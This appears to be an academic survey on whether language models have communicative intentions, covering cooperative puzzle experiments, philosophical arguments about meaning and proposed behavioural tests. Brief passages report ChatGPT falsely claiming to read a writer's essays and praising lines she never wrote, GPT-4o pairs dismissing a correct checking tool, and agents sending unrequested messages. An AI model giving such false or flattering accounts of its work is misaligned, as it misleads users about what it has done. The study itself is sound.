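*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) presents a set of puzzles for pairs of models, in which neither partner can succeed without learning something from the other. Two copies of GPT-4o played each puzzle 100 times, with up to 30 turns per conversation. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which they succeeded. The figures for people come from related experiments with different formats, so they are only a rough guide.

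| Puzzle | What each partner has | What they must exchange | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangrams | One sees a sequence of four figures. The other can arrange figures but can't see the sequence. | descriptions of the figures | 34 | 78–96 |
| Map | One sees the map and its obstacles. The other moves without seeing it. | directions and the results of moves | 55 | about 87 |
| Grid | Both see the grid. One can place only crosses and the other only circles. | who will change which square | 73 | 80–90 |
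| Scenes | Each sees the same scene with two different objects missing. | what each can see | 80 | 70–85 |

GPT-4o succeeded in 60.5 per cent of the conversations. It did best when comparing ordinary scenes, where familiar names were enough, and worst with tangrams, where it had to find words for abstract shapes. Hernandez and Wilson tested no other model, and GPT-4o is now more than two years old, so the results don't show whether current models would do better.

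The researchers had GPT-4o list the errors in every conversation, then grouped the 1,621 errors it found. About 12 per cent involved seeing or spatial reasoning, 36 per cent were failures to keep track of progress or learn from feedback, and 52 per cent were failures to check results or communicate clearly. Failure to use feedback was the error that best distinguished unsuccessful conversations from successful ones. It appeared in 79 per cent of unsuccessful conversations and 22 per cent of successful ones. Errors in checking were more common in successful conversations, perhaps because those pairs checked more often and so had more chances to make them.

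In one tangram conversation, a model submitted a sequence and was told that two of the four figures were wrong. It tried another sequence, which also had two wrong, and then submitted the first one again. In a grid conversation, the checking tool reported that one square still differed from the target. Both models said that the grids matched and the tool was wrong.

The second pair agreed but had no common ground about the puzzle, since both accepted something false. Hernandez and Wilson suggest that models tend to give in to each other, even when the one giving in is right. People in such tasks instead rely too much on their own point of view. An agreeable partner is a problem for grounding on Clark's account, because "yes" is evidence of understanding only if a partner who didn't understand would have said "no".

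The researchers then gave both partners six instructions, one for each kind of error. Over 200 new conversations, success rose from 60.5 to 70.5 per cent. It rose on every puzzle, although the increase on any single puzzle could have been chance. So some of the failures came from poor default behaviour rather than inability. Only one of the six instructions told the models to describe things precisely, ask about anything unclear and confirm that they understood each other. The others included advice that would also help a player working alone, such as to change strategy after two failures and never resubmit a failed answer.

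Even with all six instructions, the pairs solved fewer than half of the tangram puzzles. Some of these failures may have had little to do with communication, because a model that misperceives a figure can't describe it well. Researchers could test this by giving one model both the target sequence and the figures, so that it has nothing to explain to a partner. If it still chose the wrong figures, better questions would not have been enough for the pair to solve the puzzle.

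## Whether a language model can have communicative intentions at all

When one copy of GPT-4o describes a tangram to another, it writes the kind of sentence a person would use to tell a partner something. Some philosophers argue that it isn't telling its partner anything, however good the description, because language models cannot have communicative intentions. Others think models could have such intentions, and still others think a model's words mean something even if the model has no such intentions.

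Part of the disagreement comes from two senses of "meaning". Linguistic meaning is what words conventionally express in a community, while speaker meaning is what a speaker wants to get across. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, gives the example of a neighbour who admires a "deerhound" that is really a wolfhound. Her word applies only to deerhounds, but she is talking about the wolfhound. Grice's analysis is about speaker meaning, so a chatbot could write sentences with linguistic meaning and still have no communicative intentions.

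### The argument that models' words are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that a model's sentences lack even linguistic meaning:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have these intentions.
3. Therefore, the words that language models produce have no literal meaning.

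Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the claim that meaning requires intentions with an imagined example. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she had the animal in mind, even though nobody could reasonably have interpreted her that way.

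Pronouns create the same problem. Suppose somebody says, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. If only the speaker's intention can settle this, there is no fact about who wore whose glasses when a model without intentions writes the same sentences.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this argument to words that aren't ordinarily ambiguous, which a critic might insist still have meanings when a model uses them. They reply that all words are ambiguous in a wider sense. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could give them different meanings, so something has to determine which language a speaker is using. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. But a speaker can't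 simply choose a meaning. If she says this to Canadians in Toronto, she can't mean the back of a car, because she has no reason to expect them to recognise that.

The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe need not be deliberate, since children use words competently without having the concept of a convention. They define an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. If Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say "bat", she has the right implicit intention. She also needs implicit beliefs about what her words mean and how others are likely to take them. She can meet both conditions without having a communicative intention, because she need not want anyone to recognise that she wants them to know about the bat. A model could therefore meet this standard without having communicative intentions, but it could hardly have them if it failed the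 standard.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why chatbots' answers seem meaningful and why we often learn from them. They compare these answers to a trail left in the sand by an ant that happens to look like an English sentence. Anyone who reads English will automatically interpret the trail, and in doing so pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result ersatz meaning. If we ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and its answer mentions bats, we take the word to mean the animal, because that makes the answer relevant and probably true. This pretence can give us knowledge even though the chatbot told us nothing.

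### Meaning without a speaker's intention

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić point out that three plausible claims cannot all be true: that chatbots' words have meaning, that, as the dominant theories say, words have meaning only if their producer has communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the first claim, while Stone and Stojnić give up the second.

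In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT which of her essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT told her that it was reading every word and praised lines she had not written, but it had not retrieved the essays. We want to say that its claim to be reading them was false, and a sentence can be false only if it means something.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the claim is false only under its ersatz meaning. Stone and Stojnić worry that this way of explaining meaning away would also apply to people. Suppose a doctor wants to remind her child about a test at school but sends the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly say he followed her instructions, although she never intended to give him any. People also use words they did not intend. Someone may say "tennis bat" when she means "racket", because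 thinking of a racket activates several related words in her mind and she says the wrong one.

Stone and Stojnić conclude that a word's identity depends on how a speaker came to produce it, not on what she intended. English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment comes through French from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the one for noise began as an imitation of the sound. The word a speaker utters depends on which entry in her mental dictionary produced it and which history that entry belongs to. A language model can have something similar to these entries, because training leads it to represent "racket" differently when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby.

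On this account, as on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, what Sita said was false because the entry for the animal produced her word. Her case does not show that intentions are needed. But the doctor and the tennis player both intended to say something in English, and it went wrong, so their cases leave open whether a system with no intentions at all can produce meaningful words. Whether a language model can do so depends on whether a word's causal history is enough to make it meaningful.

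Green gives a more direct argument, which does not depend on a theory of how words refer:

1. Someone who produces a sentence in a way that is sensitive to its grammar produces real words, with their usual linguistic meaning.
2. Language models are sensitive to grammar.
3. Therefore, the words they produce have their usual linguistic meaning.

A person can say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, but not that the sentence is Swahili for "The dog barks". He has still said something about a dog, and it may be true. J. L. Austin, who studied what people do by speaking, called this minimal use of language a phatic act. If dust settled on the floor in the shape of the same words, nothing would have been said, because grammar had no part in producing them. Green leaves open whether models can do more than perform phatic acts, such as make assertions.

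The best objection is that the person speaking Swahili at least intends to use the words as Swahili speakers do, and a model has no such intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this point against Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that belonging to a linguistic community is enough for a speaker's words to refer. In an example based on theirs, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing true about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that she refers to Peano, but only because she implicitly defers to the people who use his name. The philosopher Saul Kripke observed that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, and so does not defer in this way, is no longer talking about the emperor.

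A model, though, uses "Napoleon" in the ways it encountered rather than giving the name to an aardvark, and it may need nothing more to continue an existing practice. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, similarly argues that philosophers should ask whether models meet the conditions for using words, instead of asking, as they have been doing, whether models meet the conditions for having thoughts about the world. Words depend on a linguistic system that already exists. Grindrod applies two theories of word use, one based on communities' practices of naming and one on the functions that words serve, and finds it plausible that models' outputs are meaningful.

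Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a machine can pass on meaning. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it preserves what she wrote. But a model writes new sentences, and they argue that it does so without being sensitive to meaning. Their reason is that if people spoke a language with English grammar but quite different meanings, and the training text stayed the same, the model would learn exactly the same things. This is true, but meaning affects the model through the text, which their example holds fixed. People choose their words because of what they mean. If "bat" meant an umbrella, they would write about bats mainly in connection with rain, and the model would learn something different.

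The designers' intentions can't explain what the chatbot's answer means, because the designers did not plan its content. Nobody at OpenAI decided that "those pieces" should refer to Guinzburg's essays. Stone and Stojnić do accept that a bank's form letters and the automatic signs at a railway station get their meaning from their designers, since somebody decided what information the letters and signs should put into words.

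Convention and history seem to give a model's words a linguistic meaning, at least when the context makes clear which word is being used. This does not settle whether the model has communicative intentions. When ChatGPT wrote that it was reading Guinzburg's essays, it produced a false English sentence, whether or not it wanted her to believe anything.

### Whether models lack the required intentions

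Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to show that models lack even implicit intentions, and they give several reasons. Before a model processes a text, software divides the text into tokens based on how often sequences of letters occur, not what they mean. The token for "bat" receives the same number whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. The same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, so it has no information indicating that its numbers represent language. Its training rewards it for predicting tokens, so any intention it has would be to predict a token.

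The point about "bat" is correct only for the first step. Stone and Stojnić explain that the network then combines each token with information from the words around it, so it represents the same token differently in different contexts. Anthropic's researchers also found a state in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seems to represent the idea of a rabbit and leads the model to write a line ending in that word. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition, a representation that explains linguistic behaviour in this way comes close to an implicit intention. They could reply that it represents only how the word "rabbit" is used in texts, and nothing about the animal. But whether that is true depends on what researchers find inside the model, and we can't establish it just by describing how software divides text into tokens.

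The argument from training has a different weakness. In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard points out that a system can develop further goals while learning to achieve its original one. Animals' brains, for example, may learn to seek reward in general and come to pursue specific things along the way. Similarly, a model that has to predict what people write might develop the goal of working out what they want to communicate, because this makes prediction easier. Bonard doesn't claim that this happens, only that we can't rule it out by looking at the learning procedure.

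Hattiangadi and Schoubye have better evidence in the way models choose their words. When Sita tells somebody how to get to a university by subway, she could phrase her answer in many ways, but they would all give the same directions. A model usually selects each token partly at random, and each choice affects what follows, so it may give inconsistent answers to the same question. If it recommends one route now and a contradictory one the next time, it probably had not settled on a message before it began. This argument applies less to the many answers that models give consistently.

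Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have the more demanding intentions that Grice described, because preference training reflects what raters liked on average, not what the current user believes. They also use the common distinction between an objective and an intention, which commits somebody to a course of action and limits what she goes on to consider. Someone who intends to explain the way to the station looks for a clear explanation and normally doesn't reconsider at every word whether to give one. It's unclear whether a system that selects highly rated text is committed to anything. They think recent additions, such as tools and step-by-step reasoning, don't change this, because the system still uses the same learned preferences to select its output.

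But raters' preferences shape a model during training and need not describe what it pursues afterwards, as Bonard's argument suggests. Researchers can also look for commitment. In the experiment by G. and Lindsey, the version of Llama trained for conversation seemed to settle on a topic earlier than the base version. This is a step towards a commitment to make somebody understand, though still a long way from one.

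A further reply is that the standard is too high for people, who seldom form their intentions consciously and choose most of their words automatically. If people can still have communicative intentions, critics can't deny them to models merely because a network of simple operations produces the models' words. This reply removes one argument against models but doesn't give us a reason to think that they have communicative intentions. We have such a reason for people, because children from 18 months correct an adult who has misunderstood them, even if they have already got what they wanted.

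### What a chatbot could want

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) tries to be as generous to models as possible. He adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory that a system has a belief or desire if attributing it helps us predict the system's behavior and we have no simpler way to predict it. For example, we can best predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to capture our bishop. The theory requires nothing in particular inside the system.

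To see whether a chatbot has beliefs in this sense, Frankish asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac. It answered that he had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a woman who wanted to see where her favourite author, Balzac, had married should go there. Someone could have predicted all these answers by supposing that ChatGPT believed Balzac married in Berdychiv. The method is fallible, since ChatGPT said Paris in another trial, but Frankish concludes that such models have millions of beliefs.

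Beliefs alone don't lead anyone to speak, so he asks what a chatbot wants, and arrives at a dilemma:

1. We predict a chatbot's answers best if we treat it as saying things for reasons.
2. People's reasons for saying things are communicative desires, such as a wish to inform or warn somebody.
3. We should attribute to a system only the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and a chatbot has no needs that communication could meet.
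4. Therefore, we must either stop treating it as saying things for reasons, or give it desires that it has no reason to have.

People need to communicate because they depend on each other to survive. A chatbot does not have to keep itself alive, and Frankish sees no way it would benefit from informing anyone of anything. He supposes instead that it has one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives texts and must produce replies that count as cooperative by human standards. On this account, ChatGPT said that Balzac married in Berdychiv because it believed that this was true and that saying so would be a good move, not because it wanted Frankish to know where Balzac married.

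This is a more detailed version of the imitation account, because it attributes beliefs and a goal to the model but no interest in the listener. People could also seem to be playing this game if we considered only their words. Frankish thinks we have to attribute more to them because what they say fits with everything else they do. For example, a woman who tells her neighbour that the building is on fire will also bang on his door if he doesn't answer.

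One objection is that Frankish relies too heavily on needs. A chess computer has no needs either, but he accepts that it may want to capture a bishop as a means to playing well. By the same reasoning, a shopping assistant could want a customer to understand its question so that it can complete her order. Frankish does allow for desires that serve a model's main desire, but only desires to produce particular texts. He can defend this restriction as the simplest explanation when a conversation consists entirely of text, because a model that wanted to be understood would usually write the same thing as one that wanted to write suitable replies.

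The restriction is harder to defend for systems that can act. Frankish's game has no moves outside language, but many current models can run programs, search for information and send messages on their own initiative. If the customer doesn't answer, such an assistant might try another way to reach her and hold the order until she replies. We would then have to explain how its words fit with its other actions, which is Frankish's reason for attributing more desires to people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation had exchanged messages nobody had asked for. These agents did more than answer text they were given, but they may have sent the messages only because doing so helped with their task, as the result-seeking account would predict.

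### Playing a character

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan suggests describing a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, when a chatbot writes that it wants to help, the wish is the character's, just as the wish for revenge is Hamlet's and not the actor's. Any communicative intention in the conversation would also belong to the character.

Shanahan and his colleagues illustrate the difference with a game of twenty questions. A person who has thought of an object answers each question by considering that object. A chatbot may just give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates its final response, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. The chatbot was playing somebody who had an object in mind, without having settled on one itself.

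The comparison with an actor has a weak point, because actors have intentions of their own. An actor playing Hamlet intends to entertain the audience, and would stop acting to warn them if the theatre caught fire. If a model has no intentions beneath its roles, it isn't playing a role as an actor does. A model's role can also have real consequences. When it plays a shopping assistant, the customer receives a jacket and has to pay for it, which doesn't happen when a character buys one on stage.

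Shanahan could reply that the comparison is only a way to talk about models without assuming that they are like people. It is still a useful reminder that a model's statements about what it wants are poor evidence, since it would make the same statements if it were only playing the part. But if a stable state inside the model led it, across many conversations, to make sure that users understood it, that state would function as a communicative intention, whether we attributed the state to the model or to the assistant it plays.

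### Acting on feedback

Tomasello argued in 2025 that agency requires a feedback loop in which an agent perceives its situation, compares it with its goal, acts to reduce the difference and perceives the result. An infant who wants her father to look at a puppet does this when she points, sees that he is looking at something else and points again. If Tomasello is right, a system that receives one text and returns another, without ever perceiving the effects, is not an agent and so has no intentions, communicative or otherwise.

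His argument works well against a base model that only continues a text, but less well against many systems in use in 2026. A programming assistant may work for hours to get a program to pass its tests. It changes the program, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. It has a goal and information about how far it is from that goal, and its actions depend on this information.

An employee who pursues a goal her manager set still acts intentionally, so the fact that a model's goal comes from the user doesn't show that the model lacks intentions. Even if the loop belongs to the software around the model, the model has to work out what each error means and what to do about it. Denying that reading an error message is perception would exclude models only if perception had to involve a body or something like eyes, and Tomasello would need a separate reason for requiring this.

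A feedback loop isn't sufficient for having intentions, however, because a thermostat has a feedback loop but no intentions. It measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and turns on the heating. For a system to have a communicative intention, the loop's goal must be for the listener to recognise what the system wants from her, and the system must use her reactions to check whether she has and to clear up any misunderstanding.

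A model could work with tools for days without doing any of this. Suppose it emails a supplier to order a part, reads the replies only to find out whether the part is on its way, and stops once the part arrives. Long periods of independent work are therefore better evidence against Tomasello's general doubt about agency than they are evidence of communicative intentions.

### What behaviour could settle

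Bonard proposes to answer the question with tests. Researchers would first use the best available theory to identify the mental abilities that human communication requires. They would then find experiments that reveal these abilities in people and adapt the experiments for AI systems. If a system did as well as people across many such experiments, we would have evidence that it can communicate with us.

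A conversation that feels real does not show that a program has communicative intentions. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program called ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist. When a user mentioned her mother, it might reply, "Tell me more about your family." Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew that he had written the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Anyone who reads ELIZA's 200 or so lines of code can see that it only matches keywords and rearranges the user's sentences. Nobody can read a modern network this way, so Bonard turns to tests.

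The philosopher Ned Block devised the best-known objection to judging minds by behaviour alone. In Bonard's version, scientists predict how a woman called Val would respond to anything she might hear, and store the responses in an enormous table. A robot that looks up its replies in the table would talk exactly like Val without understanding anything. It could also pass a test about false beliefs if the answers were in the table.

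Bonard replies that the tests should examine the steps between a system's input and output. He counts activity inside a brain or network as behaviour for this purpose, and the table would fail because it has no such steps. This is a good reply to Block, but it requires some understanding of how the network works. Bonard's method includes experiments in which researchers change a model's activations and observe its answers, as much as it includes conversations.

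Evidence of this kind would affect some of these positions more than others. Frankish should be the easiest to persuade, because on his theory a model wants to inform people if we need to attribute that desire to it to predict what it does. Researchers can also test Tomasello's requirement by checking whether a model adjusts its messages when a listener misunderstands. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that implicit attitudes show in behaviour, but their doubts concern how a model produces its words, so evidence from inside models would matter more to them than fluent conversation. They should reconsider if a representation of the animal, and not only of the word, explained why a model wrote "bat".

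Experiments on models can't determine whether meaning requires intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could agree with Green about everything a model does and still deny that its words mean anything. Evidence about people is more relevant, such as how they judge Sita's statement or the message that the doctor sent to the nurse by mistake. Experiments can show whether a chatbot playing twenty questions has settled on an object, but not whether we should attribute that choice to the model or to the character it plays.

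### Intention and consciousness

Bonard's method relies on functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causes and effects. Fear, for instance, is a state that arises when we judge that we are in danger and that leads us to avoid the danger. In this sense, a communicative intention is a state that leads a speaker to choose words so that her listener will recognise what she wants, and to try again if he doesn't. This definition does not require the speaker to feel anything.

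Following Block, Bonard distinguishes two kinds of consciousness. A system has access consciousness of a piece of information if it can use the information freely in reasoning, action and speech. It has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be in its state, as there is something it is like to feel pain. Researchers can test for access consciousness, at least in principle, because it is defined by what a system can do with the information. Phenomenal consciousness is harder to test for, because we can imagine a system that passes every test and feels nothing.

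Some theories of communication involve consciousness. The philosopher François Recanati holds that what a speaker says must be consciously available to the person interpreting it. Bonard thinks access consciousness would be enough for this and for notions like common ground. If so, a model could have everything that communication requires even if we didn't know whether it had any experiences.

Emotional conversations may be an exception. Someone who tells a friend about her grief may want him to understand how it feels, not just to know that she is grieving and why, and perhaps he can do this only if he can have such feelings himself. Bonard replies that this would make a system without feelings incapable of only some kinds of communication. A shopping assistant could still ask a customer which jacket she wants. Philosophers who hold that a mind can't grasp any concept without experience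 would disagree, and no test of behaviour would change their minds, but Bonard believes they are in a minority.

Consciousness does not guarantee a communicative intention either. The dinner guest who moves her empty glass without wanting to be caught is conscious of what she is doing, but she does not intend to communicate.

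## Behavioural tests that could separate intention from imitation

A language model's statements about what it wants are poor evidence, so researchers have to look at what it does. Biologists can't ask animals what they want, so they have developed ways to judge from behaviour whether a signal is intentional.

### Criteria from research on animals

In *Exorcising Grice's ghost*, Townsend, Koski and colleagues (2017) propose that an animal communicates intentionally if it meets three conditions:

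1. It acts with a goal.
2. It voluntarily directs signals at a recipient as a means to that goal.
3. Its signals regularly change the recipient's behaviour in ways that serve the goal.

An animal with a goal should persist or try a different signal when it fails, and stop when it succeeds. Townsend and colleagues illustrate this with a 2013 experiment by Schel and others, who showed moving model snakes to wild chimpanzees in Uganda. The chimpanzees tended to stop calling when the others were safe, whether or not they were safe themselves. They also made more of certain calls when a friend arrived, but not when other chimpanzees did, so they seem to have directed these calls at particular listeners. The experiment did not directly measure how the calls affected the listeners, so the third condition remains open.

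Each of these signs has a simpler explanation on its own. An animal may have learned to signal whenever it sees a face, or it may keep signalling because it is upset, and calm down when it gets what it wants. Townsend and colleagues therefore look for several signs in the same signal. *Begging with a Purpose?* (2026), a study of Hanuman langurs, points out that researchers still define the signs differently. This makes species hard to compare.

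A chatbot's reply goes to whoever wrote to it because the software sends it there, so this is weak evidence that the model intends to address that person. *Convergent Minds* (2017) argues that intentionally addressing an utterance to someone is enough for the open communication Grice described. If so, researchers could learn a lot by letting a model choose whom to address, or whether to address anyone.

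Persistence is also easy to misread, because a communicator with a goal should change a message that has failed, not just repeat it. In one of the puzzles that Hernandez and Wilson gave to pairs of GPT-4o models, a model named a pink flip-flop as a missing object, learned that this was wrong and then named it again. Hernandez and Wilson found that pairs still working at turn 12 had a 37 per cent chance of succeeding, and that the chance was 19 per cent at turn 20.

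Townsend and colleagues deliberately leave out of their three criteria whether an animal wants anyone to recognise its intention. *Exit Ghost?*, a reply to their paper, objects that the Gricean view explains things about human communication that these criteria ignore. The omission is more serious for language models, because a model that sought only results could meet all three criteria. Ordinary conversations can't expose such a model either, because being understood and getting results usually go together. As *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* notes, a speaker has to be understood before she can achieve her other goals. Researchers therefore need situations in which a speaker can achieve one without the other.

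### What the three accounts predict

The table describes five such situations. In familiar settings, the imitation account predicts that a model will do whatever people usually do, so its column gives its predictions for unfamiliar settings.

| Situation | Imitation account | Result-seeking account | Understanding-seeking account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner misunderstands the model but does the right thing by luck. | The model rarely corrects her. | It moves on, because it has what it wanted. | It corrects her. |
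| The partner knows one of two facts and lacks the other. | It mentions the fact that people usually mention. | It tells her the missing fact if the task depends on it. | It does the same. |
| A phrase comes from a partner who shares its history, or from a newcomer. | It interprets the phrase in the same way from both. | It checks what the newcomer means if a mistake would be costly. | It checks even if a mistake would cost nothing. |
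| The partner understands the model, but the model gets no reward. | It reacts to wording such as "Got it", whether or not she has understood. | It keeps rewording the message. | It stops explaining. |
| The model can influence the partner only if she doesn't notice. | It tells her in the usual way, which defeats the purpose. | It hides its part, and has no preference for openness when both ways work. | It prefers openness when both ways work, and hides its part only if it must. |

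Most of these tests need the model to be the speaker. Tests of listening can't replace them, because *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that models which judge other people's wording well don't reliably choose good wording themselves. On one task, a small Llama model did worse as a speaker on the items it had judged correctly.

### A misunderstanding that does no harm

In experiments, children as young as 18 months correct an adult who misunderstands their request but hands over the right object. A proposed adaptation for models could use a partner who controls files the model can't open. The model asks for "the March report", meaning this year's. The partner replies, "Last year's? Here you are," but attaches this year's by mistake. In the control condition, she attaches the same file and writes, "This year's? Here you are."

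The model keeps the file whatever it says next, and it is told that it will never deal with this partner again. A correction therefore cannot be meant to stop her from taking the file back or misunderstanding the next request, two selfish reasons that the experiments with children did not rule out.

Researchers call this kind of correction third-position repair. A speaker says something, the listener's response reveals a misunderstanding, and the speaker corrects it (*Repairs in a Block World*, 2024). That paper tests whether models can interpret such corrections, whereas here the model has to make one. Research on how models handle repair over several turns is at an early stage, according to *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026).

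Suppose researchers run 100 trials of each kind. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Corrections after a misunderstood success | Corrections after an understood success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding-seeker | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Result-seeker | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Imitator in a familiar setting | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Imitator in an unfamiliar setting | 25 | 10 | 15 |

Subtracting the second column removes the corrections that a model makes even when nobody has misunderstood it. We can estimate how much the understanding-seeker's difference might vary by chance from its standard error:

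√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 0.055

This is about 5.5 percentage points, so the true difference probably lies between 49 and 71 points. The result-seeker's 2 points could easily be due to chance.

The imitator looks just like the understanding-seeker until the setting changes, when its difference shrinks from 60 to 15 points. But a model that wanted to be understood might also make fewer corrections in a strange setting, because it failed to notice the misunderstandings. After each trial, researchers should ask the model what the partner thought the model wanted. Suppose it noticed only 30 of 100 misunderstandings but corrected 25 of those 30, or 83 per cent. The drop would then show a lack of skill at noticing misunderstandings, and we couldn't conclude that the model was only imitating.

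### What the partner does not know

In the earlier example of the landlady, one message says that the key is under a flowerpot and another says that the lock sticks. A guest who has seen only one of them asks how to get in. Researchers could turn this into a behavioural test by letting the model send him only one of the two facts. As a control, they would swap which message he has seen and keep his question the same. A model that always mentions the key is giving the usual answer without considering what he knows.

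The limit of one fact is important. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) propose a formula for how fully an instruction conveys what a listener needs. In their task, three "Directors" each see one side of a Lego structure and tell a "Builder" which blocks to place. In plain words, their score for an instruction is:

true facts it states / (all facts it states + missing facts it leaves out)

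A fact is true if it matches the Director's view, and missing if the board doesn't yet show it. Suppose a Director can see five blocks, three of which are already on the board. An instruction that mentions only the two missing blocks scores 2/2, or 1, and mentioning just one of them scores 1/2. But a Director who lists all five blocks also scores 1 (5/5), so she can get full marks without considering what the Builder already knows.

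VanderHoeven and colleagues also measured how much performance falls when models have to instruct each other. A single Builder that could see all three views ended with 92 to 93 per cent of the blocks in place. When the Builder had to follow Directors' instructions, it ended with 40 to 46 per cent in place, although every model could still see all the views. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of communicating, because the single Builder also received three correct moves to choose from at each step.

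In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the proposed test. They asked OpenAI's o3 and human participants to persuade a partner to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knew nine facts about the proposals, and the partner lacked four of them. Two particular facts would win the partner over, but learning all of them would lead her to choose a different proposal.

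The persuader could see what the partner knew and valued in half the games, and had to find out by asking in the other half. The partner was first a program that chose rationally, answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing, then a person playing a role with assigned values, and finally a person with her own values. The table shows the percentage of games in which the partner chose the persuader's proposal.

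| Partner | What she knows and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | visible | 65 | 22 |
| Program | hidden | 6 | 29 |
| Person playing a role | visible | 66 | 35 |
| Person playing a role | hidden | 51 | 34 |
| Person with her own values | visible | 94 | 54 |
| Person with her own values | hidden | 43 | 37 |

A persuader who disclosed six facts at random would win over the program about 7.5 per cent of the time, so o3 did no better than chance when it had to ask. The model disclosed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while people disclosed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which o1-preview won 78 per cent of the visible games but, like o3, did not reliably beat chance in the hidden ones.

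With human partners, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, even in the hidden games. But what it said to partners who were playing a role would have persuaded the program in only 2 per cent of those games. The human partners could volunteer information, and they sometimes chose the persuader's proposal when they lost nothing by it. A model's success with real people is therefore weak evidence that it keeps track of what they know.

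o3's failure with the program is not conclusive either. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have had trouble with planning or memory, or with a partner that gives so few conversational cues. o3 dates from April 2025. Newer models may do better, but they could do so without wanting to be understood, because the game rewards only the partner's choice.

### The same words from two partners

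How infants interpret an adult's pointing depends on whether they have shared an activity with that adult. Another proposal adapted from the infant studies is a test for models that could use tangrams. Over several rounds, the model and its partner Ana come to call a kneeling figure "the waiter". Another figure, standing upright with a tray, looks much more like a waiter. The model then receives the message "Move the waiter", either from Ana or from Ben, who has just joined. Ana must mean the kneeling figure, but Ben probably means the upright one.

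In the control condition, Ben has read the whole conversation before he writes. The model should interpret him as it would Ana, so it can't pass by associating each name with a different figure. To separate the result-seeking and understanding-seeking accounts, researchers could make both figures score the same. A result-seeker would then have no reason to ask Ben which figure he meant.

People connect names with particular partners. *Private Etymology* (2026) cites a 2003 study in which Metzing and Brennan showed that listeners can have difficulty when a partner unexpectedly abandons a name the two have established. Psychologists call this kind of temporary agreement on a name a conceptual pact.

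In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) looked for such pacts in 45 pairs of GPT-5 models and 42 pairs of people playing a tangram game. Partners may use the same words simply because they are describing the same figure, so the researchers also compared descriptions by speakers from different pairs, matched for the figure and the stage of the game. These speakers had all described the figure before, but not to each other.

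Human partners shared more words than mismatched human speakers did, and the difference grew during the game. GPT-5 partners shared nearly all their words, but so did mismatched GPT-5 speakers, so the overlap is not evidence of common ground. GPT-5 used about 129 words per round, compared with 21 for people. It still identified the right figure in 95 per cent of rounds, while people did so in 99.8 per cent.

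However, the GPT-5 pairs had few chances to form pacts. They averaged about 20 rounds with a board of 20 figures, or roughly one round per figure, whereas people played nearly four per figure. Two copies of one model also tend to describe a figure similarly even if they have never interacted. In another tangram study, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), models did develop conventions with each other, but not with people.

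*LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gradually adjusts its grammar to its partner's about as much as people do, so adapting to a partner isn't enough to show common ground. The model also has to use what it knows about the partner, and it can score highly without doing so.

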